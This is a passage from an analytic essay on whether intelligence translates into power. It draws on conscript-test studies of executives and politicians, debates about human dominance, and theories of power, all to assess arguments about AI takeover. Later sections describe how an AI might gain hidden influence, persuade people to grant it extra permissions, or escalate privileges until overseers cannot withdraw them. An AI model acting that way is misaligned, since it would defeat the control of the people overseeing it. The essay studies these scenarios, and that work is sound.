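The non-cognitive score, which comes from the psychologist's interview, was the best of the three predictors of becoming a chief executive. Adams and colleagues gave it a weight of 58 per cent in the combined measure, compared with 31 per cent for cognitive ability and 12 per cent for height. By their estimates, an extra ten centimetres of height went with about the same increase in a man's chances as 9.1 IQ points. Perhaps tall men have more confidence, or perhaps company boards prefer tall candidates.

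These estimates support step 1 of the single-axis argument as a tendency, since the heads of larger companies had higher cognitive scores. But they don't support the idea that the cleverest men end up in charge. The average doctor scored higher than the average head of a large company, and only 17 per cent of those heads scored in the top 4 per cent of test takers.

Even together, the three traits leave most of the selection unexplained. More than 60,000 men had a combination at least as good as that of the median head of a large company. Some became doctors or engineers and may never have wanted to run a company, so Adams and colleagues looked separately at the roughly 18,000 who had gone into management. That was still more than a hundred for every man who ran a large company. Some of these managers would have disliked the pressure and publicity of the top job, but Adams and colleagues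 doubt that this explains so many cases.

Companies may prefer a candidate with a good record to a more talented one without experience. Early jobs would then matter a great deal, and who gets them depends partly on luck. Heirs have a more direct route to running a company. The chief executives who had inherited their position at a family firm had cognitive scores 0.27 standard deviations lower than those of chief executives at non-family companies, after adjusting for company size.

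The pattern is similar for pay. The heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the average man. Compared with men of equal cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height, they still earned 9.6 times as much. If pay partly reflects the power of a post, little of that power seems to be related to the traits the army measured at 18.

### Politicians

Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish politicians had higher cognitive scores than the average man of working age, although economists have sometimes predicted that politics would attract less able people because capable people give up better careers to enter it. Across the six elections studied, the average man scored 5.1, while unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils averaged 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members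 of parliament 0.84. Leadership scores rose in the same order, from 5.3 to 6.8.

Family background explains only part of this. The gap in cognitive ability between councillors and their own brothers was 70 per cent as large as the gap between councillors and the general population. For leadership, the figure was 78 per cent. The politicians' fathers had earned about as much as other men of their generation, although the fathers of members of parliament were somewhat better off. Within each party, candidates at the top of the municipal list scored higher on average than those further down. Parties seem to promote people for their ability, or for something that goes with it.

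Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that ability rises steadily with political power, but one comparison in their paper doesn't fit. They say Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Municipalities spend about a quarter of Sweden's national income and run its schools and elderly care, and some politicians have turned down a seat in parliament to stay on as mayor. Yet members of parliament score higher on average than mayors on both tests. Ability therefore follows the formal rank of offices, from local to national, more closely than it follows influence.

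Finland has a different electoral system, in which parties choose the candidates but voters pick an individual from the list, so popularity should matter more. The results are still similar. Jokela and colleagues found that elected local politicians scored about a third of a standard deviation above the general male population in verbal and arithmetic reasoning, but only about a tenth above it in visuospatial reasoning, which involves patterns and shapes. Members of parliament scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation above average in verbal reasoning and two-thirds in arithmetic.

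Members of parliament stood out most in leadership motivation. As conscripts, they had averaged 23.5 out of 30 on this scale, against 14.7 for other men. This difference of more than one standard deviation was larger than their advantage in any kind of reasoning. The scale measures how much a man wants to take charge and influence people, not whether anybody would follow him, so a recluse who would make a fine prime minister might still score zero.

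Wanting to lead seems to matter more for entering politics than for winning. Men whose leadership motivation was one standard deviation higher were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points more likely to stand for a council, a large difference when fewer than 2 per cent of those eligible stand. Among candidates, leadership motivation no longer predicted winning once Jokela and colleagues allowed for other traits. The winners tended to have better verbal and arithmetic reasoning and higher scores for dutifulness, which covers honesty and respect for social rules. Part of the link between ability and office therefore comes from who chooses to stand.

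Jokela and colleagues cite a study by Edin and colleagues (2022), which found that the economic return to non-cognitive skill roughly doubled between 1992 and 2013 and came to exceed the return to cognitive skill. Jokela and colleagues looked for a similar trend among Finnish politicians but found none. Still, the correlation between intelligence and earnings depends on which skills employers pay for at the time.

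### What army records miss

The most obvious gap is that neither army routinely tested women. Dal Bó and colleagues partly fill it with a score based on how much people earn compared with others of the same age, education and kind of job. On that score, female politicians stood out from other women at least as much as male politicians did from other men. But the score can't separate reasoning from social skill, so it is weak evidence of which helped women more.

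The men were tested at 18, before they had any power, so power can't have influenced their scores. But a political leader may learn most of what she knows about people from twenty years of meetings, quarrels and lost votes. If social skill grows more with practice than reasoning does, a test at 18 will understate how much social skill matters by the age of 50. The studies may therefore overstate the importance of intelligence in the narrow sense.

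Career choice, by contrast, can make intelligence look less useful for gaining power than it is. A brilliant person may prefer medicine or mathematics to politics, so their absence from parliament doesn't show that they would have failed there. The doctors in the occupational table may avoid politics because they like being doctors. To learn how much intelligence helps people who seek power, researchers would need to compare people who want power equally. Adams and colleagues' study of managers comes closest to this, and it still found a very large pool of talented managers who hadn't reached the top.

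Cognitive tests also have a ceiling. The highest Swedish score, 9, covers everyone more than about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 126, so a very good student and the best mathematician in the country would get the same score. If an IQ of 160 brought much more power than an IQ of 130, the Swedish scores would not show the full difference.

Wages and local office are also poor measures of extreme power. A Swedish mayor can raise a local tax or close a school, but he works under national law and can lose the next election. The same records include few people who could start a war or move a currency, and they don't show what happens where rulers gain office by force. In its account of the Swedish wage study, the University of Amsterdam (2023) adds that the findings may not apply to other countries or other forms of ability.

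### The arithmetic of extremes

Data are sparse near the top, but we can work out what an ordinary correlation would imply there. Suppose power can be measured as a number, power and cognitive ability are both normally distributed, and their correlation is *r*. People whose power is *p* standard deviations above the mean would then have an average ability *r* × *p* standard deviations above the mean, which is closer to the mean than their power whenever *r* is between 0 and 1.

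A person at the one-in-a-million level of power is about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between power and ability is 0.3, people at that level average 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in ability. That is an IQ of 121 on the usual scale, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the correlation is 0.5, they average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 136. A person with one-in-a-million intelligence would have an IQ of about 171.

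| Correlation | Average IQ at one-in-a-million power | Range containing 95% of them | Overlap between the 8,000 most powerful and the 8,000 most intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 121 | 93 to 149 | 2 or 3 people |
| 0.5 | 136 | 110 to 161 | about 36 people |

The last column assumes a world population of 8 billion. At a correlation of 0.3, almost none of the most powerful people would be among the most intelligent, even though intelligence helps everyone who has it.

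This is because extremely intelligent people are so rare. With a correlation of 0.3, someone with an IQ of 171 has about one chance in 4,000 of being at least that powerful, while someone with an IQ of 121 has about one chance in 350,000. The first person's chance is more than 80 times better, but people with IQs near 121 outnumber those with IQs near 171 by about 29,000 to one, so they hold nearly all the positions at that level. The 18,000 capable Swedish managers who never ran a large company are a less extreme example of the same effect.

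Both sides of the argument can find support in this arithmetic. Critics can point to powerful people of unremarkable intelligence, since about one in 15 people at the one-in-a-million level of power would be below average in intelligence if the correlation were 0.3. Defenders can reply that a person of average intelligence has only about one chance in 3.2 million of reaching that level, and that the person with an IQ of 171 has nearly 800 times that chance. Patel's readers asked whether anyone with an IQ of 70 could become president. On these assumptions, about one in 6,000 of the most powerful people would have an IQ below 70, compared with one in 44 people overall.

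A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but a reasonable one for Swedish business. Adams and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 150 of their 1.3 million men, or about one in 9,000, ran a large company. If those men were the most powerful in business, their median scores would fit a correlation with power of about 0.25 for cognitive ability and 0.35 for non-cognitive ability. A correlation of 0.5 would put the median large-company chief executive above about 97 per cent of men in cognitive ability, but the actual figure was 83 per cent.

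Adding social skill to the calculation improves the prediction only a little. Suppose social skill also correlates at 0.3 with power, and that it correlates at 0.34 with cognitive ability, as the Swedish leadership score does. The best prediction from the two together would correlate with power at about 0.37 and account for about 13 per cent of the variation, up from 9 per cent for cognitive ability alone. Replacing intelligence with social skill as the single measure would predict power no better, and using both would still leave most differences in power unexplained.

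All these calculations assume that the straight-line relationship between intelligence and power continues far beyond the people who have been tested. If ability levels off near the top, as Keuschnigg and colleagues found for Swedish wages, then 121 is too high even if the overall correlation is 0.3. It could be too low if the highest positions demand unusual reasoning. The size of the gaps in power between people would not by itself change the result, because the calculations use only how people rank. Those gaps may be larger at the top than a bell curve allows, since one head of government can command an army while most people command nobody.

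## Did humans come to dominate through intelligence or through cooperation?

Many writers on AI rely on a comparison between humans and other animals. The differences are larger than those in the army records, which compare people with much the same kind of brain. Humans are slow and weak for their size, yet they control most of the planet, and gorillas survive only where humans let them. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. If that is right, a machine as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above gorillas would presumably control humans.

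### The argument from human dominance

Yudkowsky made the case for intelligence in his 2007 essay for MIRI. For millions of years predators evolved teeth and claws, their prey evolved shells, horns and venom, and no species won. Then an animal appeared with soft fingers "too weak to break a tree". Its body could not produce steel or get hot enough to melt metal, but it built aircraft and altered DNA. Yudkowsky was answering people who think an AI could do little without a robot body, and he suggests that anyone watching the first humans would have dismissed them for the same reason.

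According to the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's book, other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, "but we have cleverer brains". The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would likewise depend on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom thinks humans came to dominate as individuals working alone. Yudkowsky's examples include money, which he says exists only because people keep believing in it, something no single brain could bring about. Bostrom's *Intelligence is a big deal* credits human brains with complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical and scientific advances. Both sides therefore accept that cooperation mattered, but they disagree about whether a better individual mind would gain the kind of power that humans took thousands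 of generations to build.

### Alice and Bob

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that greater intelligence alone would give an agent more power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an American of today with ordinary abilities. Fetching a single pot of water could take Alice a whole day, but Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics delivered from other continents. Alice is more intelligent, but Bob has far more power over his surroundings.

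Grace agrees that much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but says it was the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between her time and his. They shared their discoveries, so knowledge accumulated. Bob also lives among many more people, who coordinate much better. Alice might attend an occasional trading meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks and instant messaging.

So human-level intelligence achieves very little by itself. Grace describes the result as "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". An AI that only matched a human mind would need the same access to the shared stock that Bob has. It might get most of what it needs by reading the internet. But people also learn by copying the habits of those around them, and a factory owner benefits from knowledge built into the machines, which may never have been written down.

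Grace then considers an AI somewhat more intelligent than any human. A person twice as clever as everyone else can buy a larger share of the technology everyone uses, but that technology isn't twice as good, because his own contribution to it is tiny. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability. Grace concludes that expecting a slightly superhuman mind to outdo such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

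That factor overstates the thinking involved, since most of those people built and ran plants and did no physics. Grace also makes an exception for work that depends on the best few minds. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10, then humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either. The first AI to solve one would overtake all of humanity by being slightly better than the best individual.

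A more basic limitation is that Alice and Bob both have human brains. Their intelligence hardly differs while their knowledge differs enormously, so knowledge seems to explain everything. If we instead compare Bob with a chimpanzee that lives in his flat and has access to his books and telephone, the shared stock is the same for both, and the difference in brains seems to explain everything. Bob would have almost none of his power if he lacked either a human brain or the shared stock. How much an AI would gain from more intelligence therefore depends on how much of the stock it can already use.

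Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing the stock and at coordinating with each other, though their power would also depend on what society permits them to do. She accepts that, if so, her correction may make little difference to the outcome.

### Cumulative culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case that humans came to dominate through cumulative culture, the shared stock of tools, techniques and customs that each generation inherits, improves a little and passes on. Grace cites his book *The Secret of Our Success* as the standard reference, though she admits that she hasn't read it. Henrich describes a feedback loop in which more know-how makes bigger brains and a talent for learning from others more useful, so evolution favours them, and they in turn allow people to accumulate more know-how. The loop is hard to start because big brains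 use a lot of energy and there is little to copy when nobody knows much. This would explain why most species never developed cumulative culture.

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Levy (2016) illustrates the idea with the central Inuit of the Arctic. They wore parkas that kept heat in but let moisture out, with three layers of stockings and two kinds of boots. Their snow houses stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, while the walls remained cold enough not to melt. No individual could have invented all of this, and perhaps none could even have learned it all.

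In 1846, sea ice trapped two British ships at King William Island, which the Netsilik Inuit regard as rich in resources. The crews were well equipped and their commander, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic expedition, but they all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the same island and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. In Australia in 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition copied a local recipe for cakes made from nardoo seeds but left out the roasting. The cakes filled them up but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

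These stories are good evidence that clever people can't quickly work out what a culture has learned over centuries. They are weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because nobody in them was much more or less intelligent than anyone else. The test was also somewhat unfair to Franklin's men, who numbered more than a hundred and had to feed themselves on land that normally supported small groups of hunters.

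Levy also cites experiments in which copying and reasoning lead to different results. Nagell and colleagues (1993) showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake, but held it with the tines down, so that many sweets slipped through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, while the children tended to copy what they had seen. The chimpanzees' response was more intelligent, but the children's habit is more useful for learning to make a parka from someone who can't explain why each step matters.

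He dates the appearance of *Homo sapiens* to around 200,000 years ago, and of behaviour that looks modern to archaeologists to about 50,000 years ago. He adds that human mastery of the world has grown enormously since then, while human intelligence probably hasn't grown nearly as much.

### Apes and two-year-olds

One reply is that learning from others is itself a mental ability. Even psychologists' narrow definition of intelligence includes learning quickly. Perhaps humans are better than apes at every mental task, including copying.

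Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans just have more general intelligence than other apes. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks involved imitation, communication by gesture and understanding intentions. If general intelligence were the only difference, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

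On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each succeeded in about 68 per cent of trials and the orangutans in 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children succeeded in about 74 per cent and the two ape species in 33 to 36 per cent. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the correlations between scores showed no general factor like Spearman's. They conclude that the human advantage can't be a simple matter of "cerebral horsepower".

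The tie on the physical tasks partly reflects the children's age. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the researchers chose children of an age at which their physical skills are about equal to a chimpanzee's. Ten-year-olds would surely have beaten the chimpanzees on both kinds of task. The finding is therefore that children are far ahead of apes socially before they are ahead in reasoning about objects. Henrich's theory needs this order, because children must be able to learn from others before they can inherit any knowledge. But the finding doesn't show whether older children overtake apes on physical problems because of what they have been taught or because their brains have matured.

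Critics also doubt that the apes had a fair test. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017) reviews studies that compared apes with children, and objects that the apes were always in cages and the children never were. The two groups also differed in age, in how researchers had selected them and in how well their lives had prepared them for the tasks. The paper compares these faults with those of intelligence tests a century ago. Cages should have lowered the chimpanzees' scores on the physical tasks too, but there they kept up with the children. The social tasks, however, required them to read a human's signals, which bars may hinder more. The children were also reading signals from their own species, and nobody has tested how well toddlers follow a chimpanzee's gestures.

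Results from other animals raise doubts about the tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports similar results for ravens. Either brain size matters very little for these abilities, or the tasks are too crude to detect differences between species. If the tasks are too crude, the similar scores of children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks mean little, although the large gap on the social tasks would still need explaining.

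Field research suggests that apes have some culture but little teaching. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) finds little evidence that adult apes teach. Adults mostly just tolerate young apes watching them. But according to *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026), Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees, objected that scientists ask for proof that apes learned their customs by imitation or teaching, yet take this for granted with humans.

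The reply is partly right, because learning from others is a mental ability and a broad definition of intelligence can include it, just as it can include charm. But the ape experiment gives some reason to think that this ability is distinct from reasoning about objects, and that early humans could have gained a great deal of power by getting better at learning from others, even if their reasoning about objects improved little.

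### Elephants, mice and a million-fold speed-up

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the review of Bostrom's book that Bensinger was answering, Davis makes a different objection to the species argument. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a huge gain in power. Davis answers that the much larger increase that came before, from almost no brain to an ape's, had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a human does to a mouse. Davis asks what happens if it is more like an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but mice don't live at their mercy. Grace makes the same point about elephants and gnats.

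Davis is right that power has not risen steadily with brain size. A graph of power over time would be nearly flat for hundreds of millions of years and then rise sharply. That is not very reassuring, since nobody could predict the steep part from the flat part. Henrich's feedback loop would explain the shape, because on his account bigger brains brought little power until there was a growing stock of knowledge to use them on. If so, Davis's flat stretch is evidence about minds that had no such knowledge to inherit, whereas an AI would inherit a great deal.

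Bensinger, replying for MIRI, argues that elephants and mice are a bad guide because machines could differ from humans in ways that no animal differs from another. He concentrates on speed. Bostrom had noted that light travels more than a million times faster than a nerve signal and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Bensinger imagines a small community of AI scientists who are no better than human ones except that they think a million times faster. He says they could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day.

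The sum is correct, give or take a year. A year has about 8,766 hours, and a million divided by 8,766 is 114. A million days come to about 2,738 years.

Davis had already argued that running faster only saves time, since a machine ten times slower can do all the same things if you wait ten times as long. Bensinger answers that saving time is what worries him. His argument is stronger, because rivals don't wait for a slower agent to finish. A chess player who needed a century to find the best move would lose every timed game.

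But the calculation gives years of thought, which are not the same as years of progress. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. If the thinking goes a million times faster, those nine years shrink to about five minutes, but the experiments still take a year. The whole project goes about ten times faster, which is a very large gain but far less than a millionfold. Bensinger accepts that such bottlenecks may exist but thinks it would be reckless to count on them.

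He also asks us to imagine a person sent back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, who might come to dominate the age. This is a strange example for his purposes, because the traveller is no more intelligent than the people of the time and thinks no faster. Like Bob visiting Alice, the traveller has an advantage only because of what later generations learned and built. Bensinger argues that fast thinkers could build up such knowledge and technology for themselves. Perhaps they could, if they had one another to learn from and something to experiment on, but Alice would not get far with 115 extra years alone.

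### Nations and their test scores

Patel thinks that human societies show the same pattern today. In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he cites the economist Garett Jones's claim that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well it does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks they helped it build an empire.

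In *Hive Mind*, Jones argues that people who do well on standardised tests are on average more patient and more cooperative, so a society benefits from having many of them. The World Economic Forum's *Why your nation's IQ matters more than your own* (2015) calls this his "paradox of IQ". Jones said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that having more very able people probably matters more for this benefit than having fewer people with low scores.

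Test scores could correlate more strongly with income across nations than across individuals even if nobody benefits from having clever neighbours. Suppose income depends only on a person's own score and on luck, and scores and income correlate at 0.3. Averaging over a million people cancels out the luck, so if countries differ in their average scores, those averages will predict average income almost perfectly. To support Jones, an extra point on the national average would have to go with a larger rise in income than an extra point on one person's score.

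Even then, higher test scores might be a result of wealth rather than its cause. Bayesian Investor's *Hive Mind* (2016), a largely favourable review, points out that scores rose over the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), which hints at this. It also notes counterevidence: Hong Kong and Taiwan had high scores in the 1960s, before they were rich. But two places are weak evidence, and good schools could have raised scores first and incomes later. Alexander (2015), in *Book Review*, likes the book but describes it as a parade of interesting studies with "not too many follow-up questions".

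The scores are also in dispute. The psychologist Richard Lynn compiled the best-known collection of national IQs, and Jelte Wicherts and other psychologists have criticised it for relying on small or unrepresentative samples, especially in sub-Saharan Africa. People with little schooling may also score badly even if they reason well. The data are therefore weak evidence on this question. And if Jones is right, higher-scoring nations are richer largely because people who score well cooperate more, so the link between scores and wealth would not show that intelligence matters more than cooperation.

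### Can copies of one system form a society?

Everything so far suggests that a lone AI would be in Alice's position, but an AI need not stay alone. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes Patel as saying that everyone overlooks the collective advantages of AIs, which have nothing to do with raw IQ. People can copy AIs, merge them and run them in huge numbers. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, but doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world. One reader replied that it is hard to separate a single AI from a collective, because an AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a collective.

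The best reply to Grace, which she partly makes herself, is that AIs could accumulate knowledge faster than humans did. Humans took a long time because each child had to learn everything from the beginning, and much of what people knew was lost when they died. Copies of an AI would start out knowing whatever the original knew, and what one copy discovered could reach the rest without years of teaching. Levy also accepts that AIs could develop a cumulative culture, perhaps a better one than ours.

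He nevertheless sees a weakness in a society of copies. People are much better at finding faults in other people's theories than in their own, so a group with varied opinions can reason well even if its members don't. Copies would tend to have the same opinions and make the same mistakes. If a thousand advisers make unrelated errors, the average of their estimates will typically be off by only about 3 per cent as much as a single adviser's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, that figure rises to about 95 per cent, so the other 999 advisers add almost nothing.

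Levy infers that AIs would have a reason to keep humans flourishing, as a source of different ideas. That seems too hopeful. Developers or AIs themselves could train AIs on different material, and Levy admits that AIs might simulate the diversity they need. Many kinds of work also need more workers rather than more varied ideas. For example, a thousand copies of an AI that all think alike can still test a thousand different drugs.

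### What human dominance is evidence for

The history of our species shows that physical weakness doesn't hold minds back for long if they can learn from one another and keep what they learn. AI systems' lack of hands is therefore not a good reason to feel safe from them. For the same reason, a large population of AIs with access to human knowledge and the ability to build on each other's work would be a much more serious rival than one machine that beats everyone at reasoning tests.

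The human case is weak evidence for any more exact claim. Only one species has dominated the planet in this way, and it had skilful hands, speech and long childhoods as well as a large brain, so we can't tell how much each contributed. We also can't infer how much power a given gain in intelligence would bring, because the same kind of brain has supported both Alice's life and Bob's.

The comparison with gorillas also leaves out that humans design AI and have a chance to decide what it learns and whether to make more of it, which gorillas never had with us. The Oxford Martin School's summary of Bostrom's book mentions this as our one advantage: "we get to make the first move".

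## How much power comes from position, trust and physical means?

A company that builds an AI system can decide which accounts, tools and machines the system may use. This gives the company some power over the system, even if the system reasons better than anyone who works there. Similarly, a guard has power over a brilliant prisoner, who is as intelligent as he was before he was locked up but can do very little with his intelligence.

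### Ability and ableness

The political theorist Peter Morriss distinguishes ability from ableness. An ability is something an agent keeps when its circumstances change, such as knowing how to open locks. Ableness is what the agent can actually do in its current circumstances. A locksmith in a cell without tools still has the ability to open the door, but he lacks the ableness.

The word "can" covers both having an ability and being in a position to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who understands French. In one sense she can understand it even while asleep, but in another sense only once she wakes up.

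*What is Power?* (2023), a survey of the literature, collects several of Morriss's examples. If Abel is locked in a room, he is stuck whether somebody locked him in or the wind blew the door shut, so an agent can lack power even when nobody is using power against it. In another example, a woman owns a machine that brings rain within six hours when she presses a button. Nearly everyone can press a button, but only the owner of a working machine has the power to make it rain. Morriss also points out that a prime minister can dissolve Parliament, while the American president has no such power. Two leaders with the same abilities would differ in this power just because they worked under different constitutions.

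Some definitions of power take an agent's circumstances into account. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, says that an agent has power over an outcome, in certain circumstances, to the extent that it can voluntarily determine whether the outcome occurs. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, thinks the word "power" refers to what is possible for people, and he objects to treating power as a thing they possess.

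This matters for step 1 of the single-axis argument, which says that more intelligent agents have more power. Intelligence in the narrow sense is an ability, and psychologists try to measure it by giving everyone the same questions under the same conditions. Power depends on ableness, and so on people's circumstances, which are very unequal outside the test. Step 1 therefore needs a further premise, either that circumstances matter little or that intelligent agents can change them.

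### Power that needs other people

The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought power depended most on the support of other people. "Power is never the property of an individual", she wrote in 1970. It belongs to a group and lasts only while the group keeps together. In her account, a person is "in power" when a certain number of people have empowered him to act in their name, and he would lose that power if they all stopped supporting him.

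The swimmer who pulls a child from a river seems to be a counterexample, since he needs no group. But Arendt distinguished power from strength, force and violence, so she could say that the swimmer has strength rather than power, which makes the disagreement partly verbal. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, discusses a definition by Arash Abizadeh that avoids this disagreement. It defines an agent's social power as its capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of others. An individual can then have power, but measuring it requires counting the helpers.

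Patel's view of rulers is close to Arendt's. He says power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. On this view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate and that government gives him a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning. In Go, for example, a player can carry out a strategy without getting anyone else to cooperate.

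Authority can also come from small details of procedure. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, mentions studies of US state supreme courts in which decisions went with the first voters more often when judges voted in order of seniority than when they voted in reverse or random order. Voting first apparently helps more when the voter is also senior, even though each judge has only one vote.

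Authority often results from ability, since a leader usually has to win people's trust before they obey her, but it can outlast the ability that earned it. A ruler whose mind is failing may still have an army's obedience for years. Authority can also pass to someone who did nothing to earn it, as when an heir takes over a family firm.

Grace applies the same reasoning to AI. A person's access to what society offers depends on whether they are employed, listened to, paid, a citizen or the president. An AI system may do excellent work and have none of these advantages. If its owners sell the work and keep the proceeds, the system gains no money to spend on anything else. It might still gain a little influence, for example by writing an advertisement that sells the product and also slightly furthers its own goals.

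Trust is a separate difficulty. Grace points out that an employer who can't tell what an AI system values takes a risk in using it, even if the system is harmless. Where the risk matters, a human with good software may get the job instead. But this protects humans only while the two perform about equally well. Grace acknowledges that if the system is much better, employers will have a strong reason to accept the risk.

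### Locks and keys

An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025 calls this kind of power "keyholder" power. People gain it by filling the world with locks to which they are the key. A rich man's bank responds to his password, his signature or his face. These belong to him, but they would be useless if nobody had built a bank that responds to them. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Aragorn may rule because he is the rightful heir, but the wizard Gandalf may not, however wise he is.

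Intelligence is little help in working out such a key, because most keys follow no rule. A case-sensitive password of twelve random letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, and a computer making a billion guesses a second would need about 100,000 years to try them all. A genius would guess no better than anyone else, but might think of phoning the owner and pretending to be the bank.

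The essay therefore treats intelligence as a means of getting past locks. It borrows the term "privilege escalation" from computer security, where it means gaining more permissions than one was given, often by a route the designers overlooked. The essay suggests that a high enough level of intelligence might allow sudden and very large jumps in power, but that probably no individual has made a jump that drastic and rapid since humans began to allocate resources by privilege. The rise of humans over other animals is a poor precedent, because there was no keyholder power before humans created it.

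The essay adds that political leaders may underestimate this danger because, in their experience, position nearly always beats cleverness. Its author admits that people who worry about superintelligence may have the opposite bias, since many are self-taught outsiders who hope to get ahead by thinking.

An agent can also get around someone's control while remaining subject to it. *What is Power?* also covers the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit, who imagines a slave cunning enough to do whatever he likes without his master interfering. The slave's intelligence has given him a good deal of ableness, but he still has a master, who could take it away at any time. An AI system that persuaded people to give it extra permissions would be in the same position until it could prevent people from withdrawing them.

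### Bodies and machines

An agent with no body and no machines can do nothing directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the power to understand French, which involves no action, from the ability to speak it. A mind that could receive messages but never send any might understand that a child was drowning but could do nothing to save the child.

If the mind has a telephone, it can call the swimmer. In 2024 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described a future "country of geniuses" running on computers. In a passage that Brothers Judd reproduces, he says it could act in the real world by directing or assisting teams of humans, among other means. This seems right, but somebody has to answer the telephone, believe the caller and be near enough to help. Having no body is therefore a greater handicap in an emergency than in a project lasting years, which leaves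 time to find and pay willing people. If a machine is already connected to a network, the mind may need only a password to control it.

Some philosophers don't count physical force as power. Rainer Forst holds that power works by influencing the reasons people act on. On his view, a dictator who silences a dissident with threats has power over her, but if he has her killed, his power has probably broken down. Gilabert replies that a threat works only if the victim believes the dictator could carry it out, so the power to kill must come first. He adds that dictators sometimes acquire weapons just to get rid of opponents, whether or not this deters anyone else.

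Parietti follows Arendt and argues that organised violence must rest at some point on persuasion. The two positions fit different cases. One man with a rifle needs nobody's agreement to shoot the person in front of him. A dictator with millions of subjects needs thousands of people to carry rifles, and they can refuse. How many people must agree depends on the available machinery. If one person or one AI system could direct ten thousand armed machines, much of the need for consent would disappear, though somebody would still have to build and repair them. Arendt's account of power may therefore become less true.

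Physical work also takes time that faster thinking can't always shorten, as with the ten-year research project that included a year of experiments. If a share *s* of a project's time is spent waiting for the physical world, faster thinking can speed up the project by a factor of at most 1/*s*. That limit is two if half the time is spent waiting, and a hundred if 1 per cent is.

A better thinker might also need fewer experiments. If it chose them so well that one month of tests replaced twelve months, the ten-year project would take about a month, which is 120 times faster. It is hard to say how far this could go. The laws of physics describe how things change, but nobody can work out from them alone what is in a particular patient's liver. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Grace's examples are tic-tac-toe, which a careful human already plays perfectly, and forks, which are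 already nearly as good as they can be.

Amodei expects the amount that intelligence adds to vary by task and field. He rejects both the view that it is "magic fairy dust" and the view that it would add very little. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his proposal to borrow an idea from economics, the marginal return to a factor of production. This is the extra output from one more unit of a factor when everything else stays the same. His example is an air force with no spare planes, which gains little from extra pilots. Amodei wants people to ask how much more intelligence would add, and what runs short when there is plenty of it.

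### Multiplying and adding

A simple model shows how much depends on the way the inputs combine. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose that

power = intelligence^0.3 × social skill^0.3 × resources^0.4

Here "resources" covers money, office, machines and permission to use them. An ordinary agent scores 1 on each input and so has a power of 1. An agent with ten times the intelligence has about twice the power (10^0.3). An agent would need more than 2,000 times the ordinary intelligence to get ten times the power from intelligence alone. An agent with no resources has no power, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

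Now suppose instead that the inputs add up:

power = 0.3 × intelligence + 0.3 × social skill + 0.4 × resources

| Agent | Power if inputs multiply | Power if inputs add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 times the intelligence | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 times the intelligence | 7.9 | 300.7 |
| 1,000 times the intelligence, 1% of the resources | 1.3 | 300.3 |
| 1,000 times the intelligence, no resources | 0 | 300.3 |

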